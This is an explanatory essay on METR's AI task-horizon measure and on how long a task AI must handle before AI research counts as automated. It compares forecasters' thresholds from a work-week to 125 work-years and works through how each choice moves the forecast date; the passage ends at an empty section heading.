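# What length of task AI must handle before AI research is automated

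## What a task horizon measures and what counts as automated research

The task horizon of an AI system is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that the system completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often at shorter tasks and less often at longer ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in 2025, and forecasters soon adopted it. Horizons have grown from a few seconds to many hours since 2019. If this trend continues, they will eventually reach tasks long enough that AI could carry out AI research by itself. This would matter because AI that improves AI might speed up all later progress in the field.

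The weak point in forecasts based on task length is deciding how long is long enough. Forecasters' answers range from a working week to more than a century of work, and the choice moves the forecast date by years. They disagree partly about what research demands and partly because people use "automated research" to mean anything from a useful coding tool to a laboratory that runs without people.

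### How METR arrives at a number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Sixty-six of them are single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script. Longer tasks include finding the bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and working out from examples how one data format turns into another, then writing the script that does it (56 minutes). The longest include seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each and software tasks that take up to thirty hours.

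Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, were timed doing most of these tasks. Their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

The models then try the same tasks. Each model runs inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and carries it from one step to the next. Models made about eight attempts per task in the original paper and now make six, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which for the eight-hour research problems is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

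The result is a heap of passes and fails, each with a human time attached. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve through the heap:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task and t is the human time for that task. The fit picks the values of h and β that best match the model's record. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, governs how fast success drops off as tasks get longer. Its effect is easier to see in odds, the ratio of successes to failures, because the formula amounts to

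$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

With β at 1, a task twice as long has half the odds.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether firms will write their own software, gives the highest estimate on METR's older chart as 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. The estimate is for a model released in April 2026, evidently Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to the chart in May. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (17.4/3.1)^β, and β is about 0.80. With that slope, the model should complete 91% of one-hour tasks, 34% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and 14% of tasks that take a month. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at 17.4 hours.

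Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a forecast that names a threshold without a success rate is ambiguous by that factor. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first-named author, explains in a later note for METR that nobody can supply a 99% horizon because it would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Kwa adds that even the 80% figure is not really a second measurement, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and the middle separately.

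"Half the time" could mean that a model always solves half of all two-hour tasks and never solves the others, or that it has an even chance at each. In practice, the answer is between the two. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and sometimes passed and sometimes failed the rest.

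The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. The assumption holds up reasonably well except between about two and thirty minutes, where extra human time adds almost no difficulty for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fits to shorter tasks cannot show whether equal multiples are equally hard to achieve in the range of weeks and months.

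### Hours of labour, not hours of running

The hours in a task horizon measure how long people took to do the tasks. People often misread a 16-hour horizon as meaning that an agent can work alone for 16 hours. METR points out that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. Another agent may run for three days on a task that a person would finish in a morning, but the extra time doesn't raise its horizon.

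In the note for METR, Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could solve them in parallel in an hour. A long task, in METR's sense, is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

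Long horizons are measured in working time, not calendar time. A work-week is 40 hours, a work-year is 2,000 hours, and a work-month is a twelfth of a work-year, or about 167 hours. An AI with a one-month horizon can therefore do work that would take a person about 167 hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses 160 hours for a work-month.

A horizon also applies only to a particular kind of work. The figures in this debate come from self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and security that a newcomer could start without prior context. Kwa reports that the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Some tasks shorter than a model's horizon still can't be handed over to it, because they are worth delegating only at 98% reliability or better.

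### Where the measurements stop

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the specific number literally. The later estimate of 17.4 hours came with a warning on METR's chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

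METR's suite has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models' horizons precisely. Estimating the length at which a model fails half the time requires a fair number of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but none takes more than 30 hours. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software-engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time. When a model solves that many of the longest tasks, the upper part of its curve depends on a few failures, and replacing a few hard tasks with easy ones can move the horizon by many hours. METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts thousands of times and recording how much the estimate varies. Intervals for earlier models extended roughly a factor of two in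 each direction, according to METR's (2026) review of its modelling choices, but for Opus 4.6 the upper end is more than five times the estimate.

Those intervals also ignore uncertainty in the human times. For most of the longer tasks, nobody has timed a human run, so the time is someone's estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included this uncertainty in the calculation. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves were more sensitive. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long would raise them by 28 to 47%.

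METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than any in the first suite, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work-week. This headline figure is a round number given without an interval, and Faisal also reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. If those estimates were off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considers, a task rated at one work-week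 could take a person anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

Horizons have very likely passed 16 hours, but how far past is much less certain. The lowest threshold that forecasters propose, a single work-week, already falls within that uncertain range. The other thresholds are longer, some by a factor of thousands.

### Five things that "automated research" can mean

The other half of the question is what counts as automated research. Suppose a researcher at an AI company has the idea that models might learn more from the same data if the difficult documents came last. The team designs an experiment, choosing how large a model to train, what to compare it with, and how big a gain would be worth having. Someone writes the code that reorders the data and the scripts that test the result. The training run uses a few hundred chips for a week, and somebody restarts it when it crashes. The team then analyzes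 whether the gain is real or noise. Finally, they decide whether to use the method in the company's next big model, try it again at a larger scale, or drop it.

Forecasters' milestones cover different parts of this project, and the table lists them in rough order of strength. The two coding milestones come from the AI Futures Project, and the 5% figure in the last row follows the usage of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher.

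| Milestone | Definition | What AI covers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up engineers | People write code faster with AI than without it | Part of the code, under a person's direction |
| Automated coder | The company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Most of the code, including scripts for the run and the analysis |
| Superhuman coder | AI does all coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, 30 times faster, in 30 times as many copies as there are engineers | All of the code, almost at once; people still choose, interpret and decide |
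| Research parity | The company would sooner lose all its human researchers and engineers than go back to the AI of 2020 | Every step, well enough to replace the staff of 2020, though people may still improve the result a great deal |
| Full research automation | Removing all humans would barely slow research, by about 5% | Every step, with almost nothing left for people to add |

The first milestone has been reached, and the open question is how large the uplift is, meaning the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. Anthropic's safety policy sets a harder test for the company as a whole, which is met when AI capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's recent investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company has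 already met this test. Doubling engineers' speed would not be enough to meet it. If the data-ordering project takes 25 working days and ten of those are spent coding, then coding twice as fast shortens the project to 20 days, an uplift of 1.25.

The same arithmetic limits how much the coding milestones can speed up research. Even if coding took no time, 15 days of thinking, waiting and arguing would remain, unless the team used instant coding to run its research differently, as it surely would to some extent. A superhuman coder, with thirty times as many workers at thirty times the speed, would supply 900 times the labour of the company's own engineering staff, but it could still have poor ideas about what to train.

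The bar for an automated coder is lower than the name suggests. The definition compares how much a company would be hurt by losing its AI with how much it would be hurt by losing its human engineers, and losing the AI can be worse because it writes so much of the code. A company whose AI writes nearly all of its routine code but fails at the hardest tenth of its coding work might still prefer to lose the engineers, even though their loss would hurt it badly.

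Research parity has the same form and is easy to confuse with full automation. Suppose a company's research moves at a pace of one unit with its people and the AI of 2020, one unit with today's AI alone, and four units with its people and today's AI together. The company is at parity because removing its people would slow research as much as going back to the AI of 2020, by three quarters in each case. Full automation compares AI alone with people and AI together, so in this example AI alone would have to reach 3.8 units.

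Each milestone also doesn't necessarily include all the requirements of the one before. Parity requires ideas and decisions, which a superhuman coder can do without, but it doesn't require coding at thirty times human speed. An AI with decent judgment and good but not superhuman engineering might reach parity before it becomes a superhuman coder.

So when one forecaster says that a work-month is enough and another says many work-years, they may not disagree. The first may mean an automated coder at 50% success, and the second full automation at 80%. In the note for METR, Kwa raises a further ambiguity about very long horizons: whether an AI with a three-year horizon would match a person who spends three years on a project with regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. Kwa says that METR's suite has no tasks in which a person and an AI go back and forth, and concludes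 that the question has no right answer.

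## Thresholds that forecasters have named, from a week to a century

Forecasters have named thresholds from 40 hours to 125 work-years. Part of this spread comes from mixing easy milestones with hard ones, and the rest is real disagreement. The sharpest disagreement is between two colleagues whose thresholds differ by a factor of 125, though they used the same model to forecast the same milestone at the same success rate.

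The shortest threshold comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has named both a week, in a podcast interview with the careers advisers 80,000 Hours, and a month, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The longer thresholds come from forecasts connected with the AI Futures Project. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) set the threshold behind the scenario *AI 2027*. A year later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a new figure from Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, and Eli Lifland gave his own in a reply to a reader on the project's blog.

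| Who and when | Threshold | Success rate | Milestone | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist at a leading AI company, 2025 | 40 hours | Not given | AI that contributes meaningfully to building the best models | A model that codes very well is nearly a good researcher |
| Greenblatt, interview, when horizons were about 1.5 hours | A week | Not given | Close to automating a research engineer's job | Extra work on top would cover the rest |
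| METR, March 2025 | 1 month (167 hours) | 50% | AI of large economic value, possibly dangerous | New employees become useful after about a month |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 1 month | 80% | AI research may start to speed up substantially | None given for this length |
| Nikola Jurkovic, April 2025 | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) | 80% | Superhuman coder | At one month, AI needs only a little help from colleagues |
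| Lifland, April 2025, on real work | 6 months (1 week to 12 years) | 80% | Superhuman coder | Large coding projects take about that long |
| Lifland, April 2025, on METR's tasks | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 80% | Superhuman coder | The same, adjusted for easier benchmark conditions |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 1 year (3 years before) | 80% | Automated coder | Shorter tasks and lower reliability are enough |
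| Lifland, 2026 | 125 years | 80% | Automated coder | Longer tasks and higher reliability are necessary |

The ranges in brackets are 80% intervals: the forecaster gives a four-in-five chance that the true requirement lies inside.

### The case for a week or a month

A research scientist whom Field and colleagues identify only as Participant 1 named the 40-hour threshold when interviewers asked what milestones to watch for. Participant 1 liked METR's measure because "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was another five doublings away. That guess implies a starting horizon of 75 minutes, which is closer to the 50% horizons of that summer than to the much shorter 80% horizons.

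Participant 1 gave no argument for 40 hours specifically, but argued that the number should be low because a model that is really good at coding is already almost good at machine-learning research. Three other participants also described a progression from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. But the milestone was undemanding, because the interviewers asked about AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models, which a good assistant can do. If Ajeya Cotra is right that AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, models met this standard at a horizon of about 40 hours or less. The 40-hour figure is therefore weak evidence about the horizon at which people become unnecessary.

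Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that AI able to do week-long tasks might come "pretty close" to replacing a research engineer, who builds and runs experiments. People would also have to put in some "schlep", the tedious work of fitting a model into that job.

Greenblatt is more cautious in the later post for Redwood Research, where he thinks automation might start to speed up AI research substantially once the 80% horizon reaches one month. He expects AI to fully automate research engineering about two years after that, even allowing for the help that AI gives to its own development, and to fully automate AI research another three to eighteen months later. The one-week and one-month thresholds are consistent only if "pretty close" can still mean years away.

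Greenblatt names no horizon for the later stages, but his dates imply a rough one. At his assumed doubling time of 170 days, a one-month horizon would double 4.3 times in two years and reach about twenty months, or longer if the pace accelerated. He would probably not put much trust in that number, because he thinks horizons beyond one month at 80% no longer predict well what an AI can do in practice.

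Greenblatt also doubts that doublings will become much faster before the one-month mark, partly because of the skills that long tasks require. He argues that someone who can carry out a project lasting a few months already has the skills for one lasting a few years, but that the skills needed for a day or a week of work are not enough for several months. People therefore stop needing new skills for longer tasks at around a few months, and he expects AI to reach this point at longer task lengths. If he is right, tasks that take decades may require few skills beyond those needed for tasks that take a few years.

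In 2026 a reader pressed him on the stretch beyond one month, under the forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By the reader's arithmetic, a doubling time of 125 days would bring a one-month horizon at 80% in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt's older estimate. Yet Greenblatt had moved his median date for full automation forward by two years, to early 2031. He answered that he now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI, and an earlier start to the period in which each doubling takes less time than the last. He did not say that he had lowered the threshold. (He later lengthened his forecast slightly and remarked that his views were not very stable.)

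METR chose one month for different reasons. In the paper that introduced the horizon, its researchers wanted a length at which AI might do work of great economic value or cause great harm. They cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people at any task given a month of work would also surpass them at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They also noted that a new employee takes about a month to learn the job and become useful. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore learn a project's context for itself, and no longer be limited to tasks that someone new to the project could start without that context.

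Neither reason quite establishes a threshold for automated research. Ngo's claim is about an AI that beats people across all kinds of work, while METR forecast 50% success on software tasks, a difference that METR pointed out. And new employees take from a few weeks to more than a year to settle in. The onboarding argument would still account for why ability might jump at some length instead of rising gradually with each extra hour, and a month is a reasonable guess at that length. Cotra's conjecture that 80 hours could be enough falls in the same range, though it depends on whether large projects can be split into pieces that short.

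### How AI 2027 set its requirement

Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard student and part-time METR intern at the time, gave the lowest threshold for a demanding milestone. His median estimate of the task length required for a superhuman coder was a month and a half.

He reached this figure by way of its extremes. His low end was 16 hours and his high end 4,000 hours, or two work-years. Lifland and Jurkovic treat such a range as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends:

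$$\sqrt{16 \times 4{,}000} \approx 253 \text{ hours}$$

The median is about a month and a half of working time. If the low end seems implausible, raising it to 160 hours and leaving the high end unchanged gives a median of 800 hours, or nearly five months.

The low end came from METR's data on people. When METR scores people in the same way as models, their horizon is only about 90 minutes, because many of them fail at the longer tasks. An AI with a 90-minute horizon might therefore already outdo people at many coding tasks. GPT-5 passed 90 minutes at 50% success in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview passed it at 80% in 2026, but companies still need engineers. Outperforming a contractor who has never seen the code is much easier than replacing the person who wrote it. Jurkovic's other argument has held up better. He thought that an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI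 research with a small amount of input from colleagues. Even if he is right, the research might still depend heavily on that input.

Lifland reasoned from the work itself that an AI that fairly consistently completes six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects. Anything below a week seemed to him highly unlikely to be enough. His interval for real work ran from one week to twelve years, though he would have preferred an even longer upper tail. The geometric mean of the endpoints is about 980 hours, which matches his six-month estimate.

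Lifland then raised his estimate from six months to ten years, because METR's tasks are easier than real work in several ways. He also widened his interval to between one month and 1,200 years. That range spans nearly fourteen doublings, which would take more than five years at the two men's central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling. Lifland conceded that 1,200 years sounds high, but said the gap between the benchmark and real work could be very large.

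Both men asked for 80% success, and Lifland's explanation shows that this figure also rested heavily on judgment. He thought a rate below 50% would be enough if an AI were as well-rounded as the best human engineers, because METR derives a task's length from successful attempts only, so even a skilled person will often fail to finish in that time. But current models' abilities are much less even than people's. A model that succeeds at 40% of tasks within a human budget of time and money might reach only 45 or 50% with ten times as long, since the tasks it fails tend to need something it cannot do at all. For models like that, he would have asked for 90% or more. He expected a superhuman coder to be more well-rounded, so he settled on 80%, and he noted the advantage that METR already reported this number.

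Lifland put more weight on another method, which requires only that AI can complete well-specified coding projects about a month long with 80% success. It then estimates separately how long AI will take to handle what the benchmark leaves out, such as very large codebases and vague instructions. His ten-year threshold is so long because it combines all those missing difficulties into one length. It does not imply that anyone at an AI company works alone on a ten-year coding task, and nobody does.

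### One year or 125 years

The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts switched from the superhuman coder to the automated coder. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one, which the project attributes to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Presumably, if a model is more useful than its horizon suggested, that is evidence that AI becomes useful at shorter horizons. Lifland's median had risen from ten years at the time of *AI 2027* to 125 years, even though the automated coder is the easier of the two milestones.

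Replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland attributed the difference to the required reliability, the length of the tasks that an automated coder has to do, and an argument of Kokotajlo's about "escape velocity".

Different reliability requirements can explain much of the difference. Both men express the threshold as an 80% horizon, so a disagreement about reliability appears as a disagreement about length. Suppose two people agree that the hardest coding projects take five work-years, but one would accept an AI that succeeds at half of them and the other insists on 95%. With a success curve as steep as that of Claude Mythos Preview (a β of about 0.80), the first person needs an AI with an 80% horizon of about eleven months, and the second needs one with an 80% horizon of 35 years. These success rates are only an illustration, but they produce a 39-fold difference in the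 threshold even though both people agree about the work.

The length of the tasks depends partly on how to count work that many people do in parallel. If fifty engineers spend two years building a training system, adding up all their labour makes it a hundred-year task. Under Kwa's rule for horizons, which counts only labour that has to happen in sequence, it is a two-year task at most, and shorter if the engineers mostly worked on separate parts. The right length for a real system is probably in between, because the parts have to fit together and somebody has to keep the whole in mind. A commenter on *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, writes that it is unclear what task length will even mean at that scale, because people very rarely do months of software work without outside feedback and much of the work happens in teams.

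According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's escape-velocity argument is that an AI can take over AI research before it can handle the longest tasks. Its horizon must be long enough for it to keep improving, and it must improve fast enough to handle each task by the time the task comes up. Suppose a company will eventually need software that would take twenty work-years to write. An AI with a one-year horizon could not write it. But if that AI does the ordinary coding, research speeds up, and a successor with a longer horizon arrives before the company needs the software.

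Lifland says he does not feel he fully understands this reasoning. His doubt has some basis, because the argument assumes that one-year tasks are enough to keep progress going, which is close to what it is meant to establish. The argument also fits a different milestone better. The automated coder is defined by whether a company would give up its engineers now, and a company that did so would have to manage its longest projects with the AI it has. Escape velocity may be a good reason to expect a one-year horizon to lead quickly to automated coding, but it is a weaker reason to say that a one-year horizon already amounts to automated coding.

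Lifland sees a simpler difference behind these arguments. Kokotajlo feels that the progress of coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. Kokotajlo had acknowledged how little the evidence settles. In the project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% would be enough, "Or do we need 100 years?"

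### What the gap does to the date

From 1 year to 125 years is about seven doublings (2⁷ is 128). Lifland's central estimate of the present pace is 4.5 months per doubling. At that pace, two people who disagreed only about which of these two thresholds to use would have forecasts about 31 months apart.

In the forecasters' own model, the gap is less than half as long. Lifland started from Kokotajlo's settings, which put the automated coder in June 2028, and changed them one at a time. Replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months with Lifland's 4.5 moved the date to October 2028. Then raising the threshold from one year to 125 years moved it to December 2029, almost exactly the date that Lifland's settings give. So the threshold explains most of the difference between the two men's model dates, but multiplying it by 125 delayed the milestone by only 14 months, an average of two months for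 each of the seven doublings.

The reason is that doublings in the model get faster as horizons grow. *AI 2027* had a simple version of this rule, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, then n doublings take

$$D + 0.9D + 0.9^2D + \dots = D\,\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{1-0.9}$$

If D is 4.5 months, the total cannot exceed 45 months, however large n becomes. The table applies both rules to Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. It leaves out everything else that affects progress, so the entries show how far apart the thresholds are and are not forecasts.

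| 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Months at a steady 4.5 per doubling | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 3.7 | 17 | 14 |
| 1 month | 5.8 | 26 | 20 |
| 1 year | 9.3 | 42 | 28 |
| 10 years | 12.7 | 57 | 33 |
| 125 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| Any length at all | No limit | Never | 45 |

If the doubling time stays constant, raising the threshold from one year to 125 years delays the forecast date of automation by 31 months. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the same change delays it by nine months, and raising the threshold from one month to 125 years delays it by only 17. At the bottom of the table, the horizon becomes infinite in finite time, so beyond a certain point raising the threshold makes little difference to the date.

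Slower trends lengthen the time between thresholds. At seven months per doubling, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, the step from one year to 125 takes four years. Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a 10% chance to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. Starting from a task length of 3.1 hours and a doubling time of 4.5 months, the same step would take more than eight and a half years. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal to someone who expects progress to slow down, but very little to someone who expects it to accelerate sharply.

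In the *AI 2027* forecasts, Lifland required AI to handle tasks of ten years, 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half, yet the simple horizon model gave both of them a median of 2027. The difference appeared only in the late tail, where Lifland's 80% interval ended in 2039 and Jurkovic's in 2033. The medians agreed partly because the model overestimated how much AI speeds up its own development. In May 2025 Lifland corrected this and some smaller problems, and his median moved from August 2027 to February 2029.

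The shape of the trend can move the forecast date much more than the threshold does. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tried a steady exponential trend with his other settings unchanged, and his date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With a doubling time of four months, the date was 2030 even on the steady trend. He added in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he was not sure he should have left the other settings alone, especially the threshold, since a different trend would change how he understood horizons in general. That worry is fair, because someone who thinks an AI with a ten-year horizon has hardly anything left to learn should expect fast doublings after that point and should also doubt that a 125-year horizon means anything more.

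### Whether later doublings should come faster

Much therefore depends on whether the doublings will speed up, and the arguments that they will are mostly theoretical. Lifland set them out in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast conversation with the researcher Daniel Filan, published in August 2026. He argues that AI will eventually be better than the best person at tasks of every length. At that point its success rate should no longer drop below 50% or 80% at any length, so its horizon is infinite. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, and an abrupt jump from a steady trend would be strange, so the trend should bend upward beforehand.

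Lifland also argues, much as Greenblatt does, that an AI has to learn many separate skills to get from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. Getting from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks only requires it to plan a little better and catch a few more of its own mistakes, and those abilities help with all kinds of tasks at once. He admits that he has had trouble stating this argument in a formally sound way.

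The argument from infinity has a gap that Lifland and Jurkovic noticed in 2025. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than a person would. People also succeed less often as tasks get longer, so an AI could beat everyone at every length and still have a finite horizon if its own success rate kept falling. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* also questions the step from superintelligence in finite time to ever-faster doublings. In response, Lifland would change the definition to assume that the person always finishes the task eventually, and ask whether the AI can finish it at least as efficiently. The argument holds on that definition, but METR does not use it for its published numbers.

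There is little evidence for this so far. Lifland told AXRP that if AI were gaining the general skills that long tasks need, the drop in its success rate from shorter to longer tasks should be shrinking, and that this is perhaps not happening yet. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo leaned against reading this as the start of the upward bend, because progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time and nobody expects those to go to infinity. He thought a more likely cause was a large one-time increase in reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Greenblatt judged in 2025 that a plain exponential still fitted well. He gave a 10 to 15% chance that the upward bend would make doublings twice as fast before horizons reached one month, and put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%.

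Lifland has nevertheless become more confident that doublings of the horizon will get faster. He gave this a 45% chance in *AI 2027* and about 90% in the newer model, with a wide range for how strong the effect is. The newer model also measures progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling needs a smaller increase in it than the last. The time this takes still depends on how fast companies can add chips and researchers, and Lifland expects both to grow more slowly in a few years. A high threshold could then take longer to reach than the pattern of doublings suggests, because the last few doublings would fall in the slower years.

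The theoretical case seems strong enough to make some acceleration likely before horizons reach centuries. It doesn't establish when the acceleration begins, but this hardly matters for the short thresholds. A one-month horizon is fewer than six doublings from 3.1 hours, and the two rules in the table give dates for it that are only six months apart.

### Objections, and what the forecasters conceded

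Filan objected that someone with different intuitions could choose settings that fit the past equally well but make the horizon reach infinity in 2045 instead of 2027, and he asked Lifland whether that forecast would be just as legitimate. Lifland did not really contest the point. He said the 10% rule in *AI 2027* had seemed "roughly reasonable". For the newer model, he said, he had written down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what date they implied, and then fitted a curve to those judgments. He called the dependence on intuition unavoidable until people agree on a trend to extrapolate and on what its levels mean, and said that people "disagree wildly" about the level needed for an automated coder.

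In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa objected that the AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model is "extremely sensitive" to the horizon in a way that he would not endorse. Changing only the parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that parameter precisely. His own model has eight parameters and no threshold, and it predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032.

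Even without a threshold, Kwa had to assume that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, and to guess how much further progress each additional step of automation would take. He describes these values as basically educated guesses. The advantage over a threshold such as a 125-year task, which nobody can observe, is that people can at least look for evidence on how much of today's research AI does.

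Readers of the AI Futures Project blog criticized the milestone rather than the number. One objected that no company will ever have to choose between losing its engineers and losing its AI, so there is no way to settle a dispute about whether the automated coder has arrived. Losing the engineers might be a catastrophe, a bad setback, or something the company had already chosen because their salaries were no longer worth paying, and the definition does not say how little the loss must matter for the milestone to be reached. Another reader suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI approaches its spending on engineers' salaries. The reply to the first objection accepted the weaknesses but said that the alternatives the group had considered all seemed worse.

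This objection also makes the thresholds hard to test. A forecaster who says that a one-year horizon is enough can be shown wrong only if AI reaches that horizon and there is clearly still no automated coder. No one can currently check this, because METR's tasks don't measure horizons that long and people don't agree on what would count as an automated coder.

By the summer of 2026, the forecasters had largely accepted their critics' view. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from horizons. The first is that people disagree strongly about whether doublings will speed up, which leads to vastly different dates. The second is that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The project now gives most weight to coding uplift and keeps the horizon as one of two alternatives.

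## Converting benchmark hours into hours of laboratory work

The meaning of a threshold in hours depends on whose hours are counted. An AI with a one-month horizon completes half of the self-contained, automatically scored tasks that take a hired outsider about a month. An AI company would need a more capable AI to hand over a month of its own research, because its staff already know the code, its goals are vaguer, and it often needs better than an even chance of success. Lifland used a single factor of 20, chosen by judgment, to account for all these differences when he converted six months of real work into ten years of benchmark tasks. Researchers have since estimated some of the differences separately. Most of these estimates shorten the horizon, and one lengthens it.

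### The success rate that a job needs

The 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured were roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons. Whether a company needs 80% reliability depends on how much harm a failure does. If a test suite exposes a bad result within minutes, the company can discard the attempt and run the agent again, so a model that succeeds half the time is usable. But if an agent misreads an experiment and nobody notices, the team may spend the next month building on the mistake. In the note for METR, Thomas Kwa intends his bar of 98% for work like this, where reliability is critical and checking is difficult.

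Nobody has measured a 98% horizon, but the slope of Claude Mythos Preview's success curve (a β of about 0.80) gives a sense of scale. Success at 98% means odds of 49 to 1, so the task has to be shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of

$$49^{1/0.80} \approx 130$$

On that slope, a model with a one-month horizon would be 98% reliable only on tasks of about an hour and a quarter. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because a single slope has to describe the whole curve. Kwa points out that a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at the longest tasks, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

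If horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace, requiring a higher success rate delays when models reach a given task length by a fixed amount of time. METR expects them to grow at the same pace because the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at almost the same rate (every 207 and 204 days in the original paper). At 4.5 months per doubling, models would reach an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length about ten months after reaching 50%, and a 98% success rate more than two and a half years after reaching 50%.

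### Outsiders' hours and insiders' hours

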